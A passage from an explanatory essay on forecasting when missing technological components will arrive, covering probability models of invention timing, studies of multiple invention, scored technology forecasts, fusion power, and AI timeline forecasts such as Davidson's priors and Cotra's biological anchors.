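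Nobody in 1909 could reasonably have predicted that de Forest or Arnold, who was still a student, would supply the amplifier. But it was fairly safe to predict that AT&T would open the first line, whoever invented the missing part, because it owned most of the route and was willing to buy what it could not invent, as it had with Pupin's coils. Gray and Bell had no such buyer in 1875, since the telegraph companies did not want a telephone.

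## How to put a date on a known gap

In 1909 AT&T's chief engineer could predict when the loading coils would be ready but not when the repeater would, because his staff understood the coils and nobody knew how hard the repeater would be to develop.

To estimate when a missing component will arrive, a forecaster needs to know how difficult it is, how much effort people are putting into it, how many of the attempts are independent, and whether they all depend on something that somebody else has to supply. People facing an unsolved problem seldom know any of this well, but probability models let them state their guesses as numbers and see what dates follow.

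### Ten groups and a constant chance

Suppose ten groups are searching for a missing component, and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any year, however long it has already searched. That 5% is the group's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it solves a still unsolved problem. If the groups work independently, their rates add up to roughly 0.5 a year, and the chance that at least one succeeds within t years is

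1 − e^(−0.5t)

The mean wait is 1/0.5, or 2 years. The 90% range is 0.1 years (about five weeks) to 6 years, with a 5% chance that somebody succeeds sooner and a 5% chance that everyone is still searching after 6 years.

A forecaster who tries to name the group that will solve the problem first will be wrong nine times out of ten, because each of the ten groups is equally likely to win. The date depends very little on which group wins. If the other nine carry on, their combined rate is 0.45 solutions a year, so the second solution follows the first by about 2.2 years on average. The world would have waited that much longer, on average, if the winning group had never existed.

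With only one group, the forecaster knows which component is missing but has little idea when it will arrive. If the chance of arrival is 5% a year, the mean wait is 20 years and the 90% range is 1 to 60 years.

A constant hazard rate implies that the search makes no visible progress. If all ten groups fail for three years, the mean remaining wait is still 2 years. The model therefore suits trial and error, such as testing one filament after another, better than a job like putting up telephone poles. The 5% also has to come from outside the model.

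### When ten groups amount to one

Adding up the rates is right only if one group's failure is no evidence about the others' chances. Groups often share a method, so if the method doesn't work for one group, it doesn't work for any of them. Suppose any given method has an even chance of being workable, and a group with a workable method has the usual 5% chance each year.

| | Ten different methods | One shared method |
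|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular group succeeds within six years | 13% | 13% |
| Chance that at least one group does | 75% | 48% |
| Chance that a given method can work, if all ten groups fail for six years | 43% | 5% |

The number of laboratories is a poor measure of the number of separate attempts. Each group has the same chance of success in both columns, but ten groups sharing one method are much less likely to produce a solution than ten groups with different methods. If ten different methods have failed for six years, the cause is bad luck or a hard problem, but if all ten groups shared one method, they are almost certainly using a method that doesn't work.

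Groups may also be waiting for the same outside input, as everyone who worked on carbon lamps before 1865 was waiting for a better vacuum pump. If the input has a 20% chance of appearing each year and the ten groups can start only once it exists, the mean wait for the first solution rises from 2 years to 7. The second solution still follows the first by 2.2 years on average, so solutions that arrive close together don't show that anyone could have predicted the date.

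Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports on a study in which the technology writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. He found that most could not have, and that useful technologies tend to appear quite soon after they become possible. The study puts the earliest feasible date for the aeroplane in the late 1880s, when engines had become light enough, so by that estimate the Wrights flew only slightly later than they could have.

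This suggests forecasters should watch the inputs. But a delay that looks short in a history of technology can be long for a forecaster. Someone who predicted flight for 1888 would have waited fifteen years. A list of inventions also leaves out anything that has become possible but that nobody has invented yet.

### How often people find the same thing at once

In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought an invention was inevitable once its preconditions were in place and did not depend on any single inventor, but could not be known in advance. The sociologist Robert Merton found 261 cases in 1961 and pointed out that people had been independently discovering multiple discovery itself since at least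 the early nineteenth century.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argues that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time, including those usually credited to a lone genius. John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked his evidence, and he defended it in *Lemley Responds* (2011). He also cites Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner as more sceptical readers of the older lists of simultaneous inventions.

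A list of inventions made by more than one person can't show how common such cases are, because it omits the inventions that only one person made. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) instead starts from about 190 historic inventions made between 1800 and 1970, whether or not they had rival inventors. For 105 of them, more than one person had at least described a workable version, and for 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close. Potter admits that it was often hard to judge whether inventors had worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for instance, seems to have started on his process for vulcanising rubber only after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

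Independent discovery is much rarer in ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams deposit protein models confidentially before they publish, Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Among American patents, the rate was about 0.02%.

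Clancy turns these figures into hazard rates. If the chance that someone else discovers an idea is 2% to 3% each year, the chance that nobody else does in twenty years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. He thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because many more people look for them. For example, proteins that looked likely to earn many citations had far more teams working on them.

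When a whole field identifies a missing component, more people work on it, which raises the hazard rate (the chance that it arrives in a given year if it hasn't already). A correct diagnosis may therefore bring the arrival date forward, even though it isn't enough to predict that date.

The research supports the claim that it is easier to forecast when an invention will arrive than who will make it, at least for inventions that many people want. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that if discoveries are inevitable, the discoverers should be interchangeable, or even almost random. The discoverers in the model with ten groups are interchangeable in this way.

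But Lemley's explanations for the coincidences also undermine the model's assumption that inventors succeed or fail independently. Demand changes for everyone at once, or an input becomes cheaper, and inventors draw on the same published knowledge. If batteries become smaller and cheaper, many people will think of portable devices in the same year. Bell and Gray, who reached the telephone within months of each other, had been working with the same telegraph currents. Ten such inventors may all succeed in one year or all fail for a decade, so the model understates the uncertainty in the date.

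Groups that are truly cut off from each other may not work on the same problem. Clancy describes how the First World War split science into two camps, whose papers grew less alike every year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the Cold War, he took the problem to a Soviet colleague. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

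### A problem of unknown difficulty

Sometimes nobody can give even a rough hazard rate. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered one-off problems such as building an economic fusion reactor, whose difficulty people may not know even to the nearest factor of ten. He supposed that each problem has a fixed difficulty D and is solved completely after D units of effort, with no benefit before then.

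His simplest assumption is that D is equally likely to fall anywhere between a floor x and a ceiling y on a logarithmic scale. It is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 units as between 10,000 and 20,000. The chance of success by the time people have spent z units is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Once z units have failed, every difficulty below z is ruled out and the floor no longer matters. The chance that the next doubling of total effort succeeds becomes

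ln 2 / ln(y/z)

If 1,000 units have failed and the ceiling is 100,000, the chance is ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15%. It depends heavily on the ceiling, which we can't infer from the failed work. The chance is 30% with a ceiling of 10,000 units and 10% with a ceiling of a million.

With a ceiling of 100,000 units, the average of the remaining difficulties is about 21,500, so a forecaster who treats that average as the actual difficulty will wrongly give the next doubling no chance. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for using a spread of difficulties instead.

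Cotton-Barratt also considered a Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling. Each doubling that follows a failure then has the same chance of success, whereas with a ceiling the chance rises as the untested range shrinks. On the LessWrong copy of his post, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a reader asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution and whether any set of solved problems did. Cotton-Barratt had suggested estimating the shape of the curve from past problems but had not yet done so. He offered the models as starting points for people who know almost nothing.

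People often know more about a problem's difficulty than the model assumes. A known but slow method sets an upper limit on the difficulty, and a routine task that must follow the breakthrough adds a fixed amount to it. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody expects another $100 spent today to produce fusion today, because the solution clearly isn't that close. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution.

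### How a doubling becomes a date

The 15% applies to a doubling of effort, which could take two years or fifty. The table uses the same problem, with 1,000 units of effort already spent and a ceiling of 100,000. In the first row, people have been spending 100 units a year and continue at that rate. In the other rows, spending has grown by a fixed percentage each year for a long time, so the total grows at the same rate.

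| Yearly effort | Years until total effort doubles (15% chance of success) | Years until it has grown tenfold (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 90 |
| Growing 4.3% a year | 16 | 55 |
| Growing 11% a year | 7 | 22 |
| Growing 41% a year | 2 | 7 |

Four forecasters who agree completely about the difficulty could therefore disagree by more than eighty years about the even-odds date. To choose a row, they would have to predict budgets and recruitment, which have little to do with the missing component.

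Some kinds of effort help more than others. If the component depends on a few unusual thinkers working out one idea after another, doubling the number of engineers may do little to speed it up.

### Sixty-four years of failure

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used a related method for AGI, which he defined as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagines somebody who goes into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet.

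He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. If each of the 64 years up to 2020 counts as a failed attempt, the next year has a chance of 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of achieving AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

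Davidson's solution was to let the forecaster choose the first year's chance. If it is 1/N, then after n failed years the chance of success in the next k years is

k / (N + n + k − 1)

The formula also depends on a choice of how quickly failures should lower the estimate, and this version uses his preferred setting. With N = 2, it reduces to Laplace's rule.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance within 16 years |
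|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1/164 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/364 | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

Someone who expected a long search from the start learns little from 64 years of failure. To estimate a chance well below 1.5%, a person would have had to believe at the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

Davidson chose 1/300 by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals that scientists had pursued. Eleven of these had a median completion time of 75 years. He thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 was reasonable but described all his arguments for the range as fairly weak.

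He then measured attempts by research effort instead of years, counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far as one attempt. At 4.3% growth, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, a year contains about four attempts. He estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, which gives ten or eleven attempts. This raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. The estimate would have been 11% with 21% growth and 3% with 3% growth. Faster growth also means that more attempts have already failed, which limits the effect.

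Counting increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system gave 15%, because he expected that power to grow very fast. He combined the methods, assigned an initial 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a series of Bernoulli trials, attempts that each either succeed or fail. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that giving one a probability makes no sense. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that the resulting spread of possible dates is what matters and that nobody needs to believe in the trials literally. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of 1/300 remains just as subjective.

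A larger limitation is that Davidson deliberately left out of his model how close AI has come to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far less capable than AGI. Much of the omitted evidence has changed since, including the length of tasks that AI models can finish, and adding it would now raise the estimates. A forecaster who knew which component was missing could not use that knowledge in Davidson's model either.

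### Two components instead of one

Suppose a machine lacks two components, and each has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. If different people look for them at the same time, the combined rate is 1 a year, so the first arrives after 1 year on average. The other takes 2 more years on average, for a total of 3. If nobody can start looking for the second until the first is found, the average total is 2 + 2 = 4 years.

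| Missing components | Mean wait in parallel, years | Mean wait in sequence, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 20 |

Working in parallel saves time only if extra people join. If the same ten groups have to cover both components and can switch freely, their combined rate stays at 0.5 a year. They find one after 2 years and the other 2 years later, as they would if they worked on them one at a time.

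Work on hidden components tends to start only after the known one arrives, because nobody looks for them earlier. A forecaster who correctly expects the known component in 2 years may therefore wait 4 years for the machine. AT&T avoided some of this delay in 1911 by studying its faulty lines while it was still looking for an amplifier.

The number of components already supplied is a poor measure of how much work is left. Cotton-Barratt points out that one part of a problem may hold nearly all of its difficulty, so solving the rest may hardly help.

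Extra components also don't always justify a later date. Davidson tested versions of his model in which AGI needed several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first hundred years the same. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. Needing more achievements made early success less likely, so more of the fixed chance fell in later years. The model accounted for at least one achievement being outstanding in 2020, but not for how many were. An estimate based on how long other whole projects took already allows for their many parts, so adding time for each part would count them twice.

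### Ten steps to 0.4%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) instead built their forecast from ten things that would all have to happen by 2043. Their definition of AGI is stricter than Davidson's. It requires AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
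| Suitable algorithms | 60% |
| A way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| A huge increase in chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |

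Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies so many is "almost fated to produce low odds". The steps would need to average about 79% to reach even 10%.

Multiplying is correct if each number is the chance of a step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. It is badly wrong if the steps share a cause and the forecaster treats them as independent. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be easy or hard, with each of ten steps having a 95% chance if it is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Any single step, considered alone, then has a 57.5% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.4%, the same as in the paper. But the true chance that all ten succeed is about 30%, because progress is easy half the time, and all ten steps then succeed 60% of the time. Once the first few steps have succeeded, progress is almost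 certainly easy, so each later step has close to a 95% chance.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that treating the steps as independent would be a mistake, and they say they avoided it. They assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, which raised one of their estimates. They also assumed that such a world would face a higher risk of war and regulation, which lowered others.

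They may not have adjusted enough. By the fourth step, the world already has AI that thinks as well as people, learns faster and costs less than $25 an hour. A 60% chance of good, cheap robots in that world seems low, since the AI could help design them. The common deadline also links the steps, because early success with one leaves more years for the next.

A single disputed number can also largely determine the product. The 16% for running costs relies on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Davidson used a colleague's median estimate of 10¹⁵, at least a hundred thousand times lower. Someone who accepted the lower figure would give this step a much higher probability.

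Some of the gap between 0.4% and Davidson's 8% exists because the two figures estimate different things. The first three steps, which roughly match his definition, have a joint chance of 3.8%, and the other seven cover robots, mass production and the survival of the whole effort. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many outrageously wrong predictions on people who jump from one time scale to another, such as from a research result to mass use. According to Brooks, even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread after it becomes a solid product. A hazard rate for the first solution does not cover those years.

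### How wide the range should be

*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives a very broad range of dates for AGI, with a 3% to 10% chance in the next ten to fifteen years, a 40% to 45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, a median of about 2075, and a long tail. It uses "AGI" to mean AI that can affect the world as much as humanity does by working out how to work things out.

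The essay's main reason is that nobody knows how many insights are still missing. Some probably have to come in sequence, and extra researchers can barely speed that up, especially if they mostly vary the same ideas. To model this more formally, the essay suggests mixing Erlang distributions, each of which describes the total time for a given number of sequential steps. A small example shows the effect when each step takes 5 years on average.

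| Steps remaining | Median wait, years | 90% range, years |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 13 | 4 to 31 |
| 1, 3 or 10, equally likely | 15 | 1 to 66 |

The medians are close, but not knowing the number of steps more than doubles the width of the range. Correctly identifying one missing insight doesn't narrow the range much if the number of others is still unknown.

The essay also addresses a popular argument for an early date, that researchers have expanded the computing power behind AI much faster than in the past and so are quickly running through the amounts that AGI might need. According to the essay, this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and the supply of people with deep new ideas about intelligence is growing much more slowly. Davidson has since looked at another possible shortage, that of data. According to the title of a September 2026 article listed on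 Forethought's page of his publications, *Tom Davidson*, a lack of data will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent it.

The argument from missing insights is a good reason to doubt a narrow forecast, but it doesn't imply the median of 2075. In the essay, the forecaster calls the figures little more than guesses and admits to having almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. A range of several decades is also hard to prove wrong. AGI in 2035 or 2080 would fall within it, so neither outcome would show whether the forecaster had judged the problem well.

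## What scored technology forecasts show about naming and dating

Aeroplanes, electric lamps and telephones all arrived, so their histories can't show how often confident forecasts fail. Measuring this requires collections of forecasts that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome, including forecasts of technologies that haven't arrived, such as human hibernation.

Researchers have scored several collections of technology forecasts. All of the studies check whether a technology arrived, but only some check whether it arrived on time. None checks whether the forecasters knew which component was missing or who would supply it.

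### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list after that date. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, eight experts rated each forecast 1 ("Bingo"), 2 ("Okay"), 3 ("Not Yet"), 4 ("Oops") or 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

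The rule is strict, since a forecast failed even if seven judges said "Okay" and only one said "Not Yet", for an average of 2.125. The study has no separate score for dates because all hundred forecasts shared one deadline. "Not Yet" was meant for innovations that might still come, but averaging mixes those forecasts with ones that were simply wrong.

Forecasts such as the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes impressed the judges most. Forecasts of hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field reached 50%.

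Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, also implies high confidence in the first. They called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which allows odds of up to five to one, or an 83% chance. The hundred innovations on the main list should all have been likelier than that. Muehlhauser concludes that the two men were hugely overconfident.

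Older forecasts did no better. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions he studied had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't improve it at all.

### Why one study finds 76% and another 14%

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favourable result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, including a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four of them scoring each forecast. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a fully tested system, or if it was on sale or in use,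 even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if the research succeeds" became "will be available". They also dropped statements too vague to judge, and did not count technologies the forecasters failed to foresee. Like Albright, they used a single deadline and did not score dates separately.

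Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts on their dates. Their project at the Tauri Group, a consultancy, checked 310 forecasts for the US Defense Department, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, John Carty of AT&T predicted in April 1909 that his loading coils would take two years. This rule would have allowed him an error of about seven months either way, and the Denver line opened one month late, so his forecast would have succeeded.

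Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones, even though the scoring rule allowed longer forecasts to be off by more years.

The gap between 0.76 and 14% comes partly from the rules. Suppose somebody predicted in 1996 that a technology would be available in 2020.

| Actual arrival | Available by the deadline? | Within 30%? | Error in the date |
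|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Yes | No | 15 years early |
| 2015 | Yes | Yes | 5 years early |
| 2026 | No | Yes | 6 years late |
| Never | No | No | Cannot be calculated |

If a technology arrives fifteen years earlier than forecast, Kott and Perconti count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues count it as a failure. An army that only wants to know what it may face in 2020 can reasonably judge forecasts by whether the technology arrived by the deadline, but somebody planning a factory needs to know when it will arrive.

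Fye and colleagues found that forecasts drawing on experts predicted the most events that eventually occurred, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate forecasts overall. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

That fits the histories of flight and the lamp, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. The experts and the trend-followers forecast different things, and an expert can get many events right by predicting ones that are bound to happen eventually.

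### What a date score leaves out

Open Philanthropy later paid for a larger study that covered only long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, covering population and the economy as well as technology. Her analysts searched published records for whether each event had happened and in what year, and could verify 435 forecasts. They separately recorded whether the event happened, the error in years, and whether the forecast succeeded under the 30% rule.

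Mullins also found that forecasts based on trends beat expert opinion, but forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as those for ten. This doesn't directly contradict Fye and colleagues, because Mullins had no forecasts for less than ten years ahead to compare them with.

Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, but this result covers only technologies that have arrived, because analysts can't calculate an error in years for an event that hasn't happened. The averages therefore leave out technologies that are still overdue, and those delays may be the longest of all.

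Many forecasts are too vague to score with any of these measures. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), the American research organisation RAND questioned 82 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer separately and then revise their answers after seeing what the others said. One of their predictions was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) asks how accurate a weather forecast has to be to count as reliable.

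*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), RAND's own look back, gives examples without scoring them. The experts were right about artificial organs and automatic translation. One of them expected armies to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. They also expected the world population to reach 8 billion by 2100, but it had already reached 7.8 billion by 2020, so they predicted the event correctly but dated it about eighty years too late.

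Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but found it difficult to learn much from it. Forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, and there was seldom a simple rival method to compare their forecasts with. In most of these exercises, nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

### Why a trend is easier to date than an invention

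Kott and Perconti quote Albright, who explains that forecasts about computers succeeded because computing and communications had been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so a forecaster could extrapolate the trend.

A falling cost usually reflects many small improvements, so if one fails, others can still lower the cost. Suppose progress consists of n equal steps, one after another, each with its own unpredictable wait. The spread (standard deviation) of the total time is then 1/√n of its average. The spread is as large as the average for a single step, but only a tenth of the average for a hundred steps.

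The uncertainty in an extended cost trend has a simple form if each year's surprise is independent of the last. After t years, the spread in the logarithm of the cost is

s × √(t + t²/m)

Here s is the size of a typical yearly surprise and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from the accumulation of new surprises. The second comes from error in estimating the slope, and it is the larger term when t is greater than m.

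If twenty years of data show a cost falling by 10% a year, with surprises of about 5%, the cost should reach 35% of today's level in ten years. The table compares this with an invention that has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, and therefore also an average wait of ten years.

| | Expected wait, years | 90% range, years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost falls to 35% of today's level | 10 | 7½ to 14 |
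| Single invention arrives | 10 | ½ to 30 |

The advantage disappears if there is no trend to extend. Solar panels have become cheaper for decades, but the price of coal has risen and fallen for well over a century without a lasting decline. Even a steady trend can only predict when a quantity will reach a given value. To date an invention, the forecaster must also know what value the invention needs, as with the engine weights before 1903.

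### Do breakthroughs look far away until they happen?

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that five years before a key technology arrives, it often still seems decades away to the public, to most scientists and sometimes to the people about to succeed. He cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew in 1903, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 gave a chain reaction in uranium about a 10% chance and in 1942 ran the first one. His explanation was that an unsolved problem feels much the same to the people working on it whether the solution is two years away or fifty. If so, the fact that experts can't see how anyone would build AGI is not good evidence that it is far off.

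Both examples were drawn from technologies that worked. If a thousand hard problems all look decades away, and insiders say of each that it won't be solved in the next five years, they will be right 98% of the time even if twenty are solved. Those twenty will still produce embarrassing quotations. It isn't clear that Fermi made a mistake, since one in ten of the things he gave a 10% chance should have happened.

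Yudkowsky's point was narrower than the claim that whatever people call fifty years away usually arrives in two. It still holds in the example of the thousand problems, because insiders were as pessimistic about the twenty as about the other 980. A forecaster should therefore ignore the pessimism and use the base rate, which is 2% in this example. But the argument gives no reason to bring a date forward just because experts are pessimistic.

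### Fusion power

Fusion has the opposite record. In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out how hot and dense the fuel must be, and for how long, for a reactor to produce more power than it consumes. The same year, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference in Geneva that somebody would learn to control fusion energy within two decades.

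Few engineers ever get as good an identification of what is missing as Lawson's, which included numbers. But he described the conditions the fuel had to meet, not a machine that could achieve them. The hot gas kept escaping in unexpected ways from the magnetic fields meant to hold it, and each leak needed a remedy that nobody had identified beforehand.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel capsule and got 3.15 megajoules back, though the lasers had drawn about 300 from the grid. When the partners in ITER, an international reactor in southern France, signed their agreement in 2006, they planned a first test for 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034, again ten years away.

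Supporters of fusion blame small budgets for the delay, and they are probably partly right. To get the date right, Bhabha would have had to predict decades of public spending as well as the physics. His error in years also couldn't be calculated under Mullins's rules, because nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

Fusion is also a hand-picked case, chosen because it is famously late. Comparing it with Fermi's reactor can't establish how often experts are too pessimistic, but it shows that a problem can look solvable for seventy years while experts agree on what is missing.

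### An AI forecast with its working shown

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a forecast of when "transformative AI" would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains the term as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a system from several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", including the human brain and all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She then projected when the trend in effective compute, which is the computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it, would reach that threshold. Her median date was about 2050.

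Others had already tried cruder versions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict AGI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted AGI for the late 2020s.

Because Cotra had written down her inputs, Scott Alexander could check them in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten). She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but she left out the growing length of training runs. Her biggest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Together, these errors led her to forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

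Alexander puts the distance to cover at about twelve factors of ten. Simple division shows how much each error matters, though Cotra's full model was more elaborate and gave a later date.

| Assumptions | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Actual computation, Cotra's algorithms | 4.6-fold | 18 |
| Actual computation and algorithms | 10.7-fold | 12 |

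Algorithms account for six of the ten years' difference. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew roughly 70% a year. She lowered the figure because she reasoned that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad ability. Alexander says later research showed that progress is slower on easy tasks, where people have already found the simple improvements, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

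The threshold may also have been wrong. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* revises a later model by Tom Davidson, which built on Cotra's and put full automation of the economy at around 2040. Faster growth in effective compute moves that date to late 2034. A new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate lowers the compute threshold almost ten-thousandfold, which alone moves the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gives late 2028, or about 2030 on average across several scenarios. By this account, revising the threshold moved the date slightly more than revising the growth rate did.

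The reassessment has scored Cotra's inputs but not her date. Alexander calls the 2050s about twenty years too late, but he is comparing her date with newer forecasts of earlier dates, not with an observed outcome.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the whole method was unsound. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is wrong by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when a guess has no connection with the answer. More than 90% of the evolutionary anchor was the nervous activity of nematode worms, which seems a strange way to measure what an AI needs. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancelled out, and that dropping them barely changes the result. That is true of the median, but the worm figure is still uninformative and still affected the spread.

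A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had led Cotra to a respectable date, and that with a better figure for algorithmic progress she would have adjusted something else to keep that date. Alexander doubted this because Cotra had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress that existed. The reader replied that Cotra's later revision had shortened her forecast through about five other changes, so there were other inputs she could have adjusted.

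Her range is harder to defend than her median, because dates as early as the ones most forecasters now favour had less than a 10% chance in her model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, had blamed this on treating inputs such as algorithmic efficiency as fixed values. Even with every other input exactly right, allowing growth in algorithmic efficiency to range from 30% to 200% a year would have spread the date over six years.

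## Reliable reasoning: a gap named years before it narrowed

Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive without saying which component was missing. In the same years Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said AI lacked reasoning but didn't predict when it would arrive. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, trains large neural networks on examples. Marcus and Bengio used "reasoning" to mean, roughly, working through several steps to a conclusion that the examples don't contain.

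In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. By July 2026 AI systems had earned perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious math contest for school pupils. But leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture, so it's unclear how much of the gap has closed.

### What Marcus and Bengio said was missing

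In *Deep Learning* (2018), Marcus listed ten limits of the method. The fourth was that it had "struggled with open-ended inference", or drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state. The ninth was that people often couldn't fully trust its answers. He had been saying much the same since 2012, when he wrote in *The New Yorker* that such systems had "no obvious ways of performing logical inferences".

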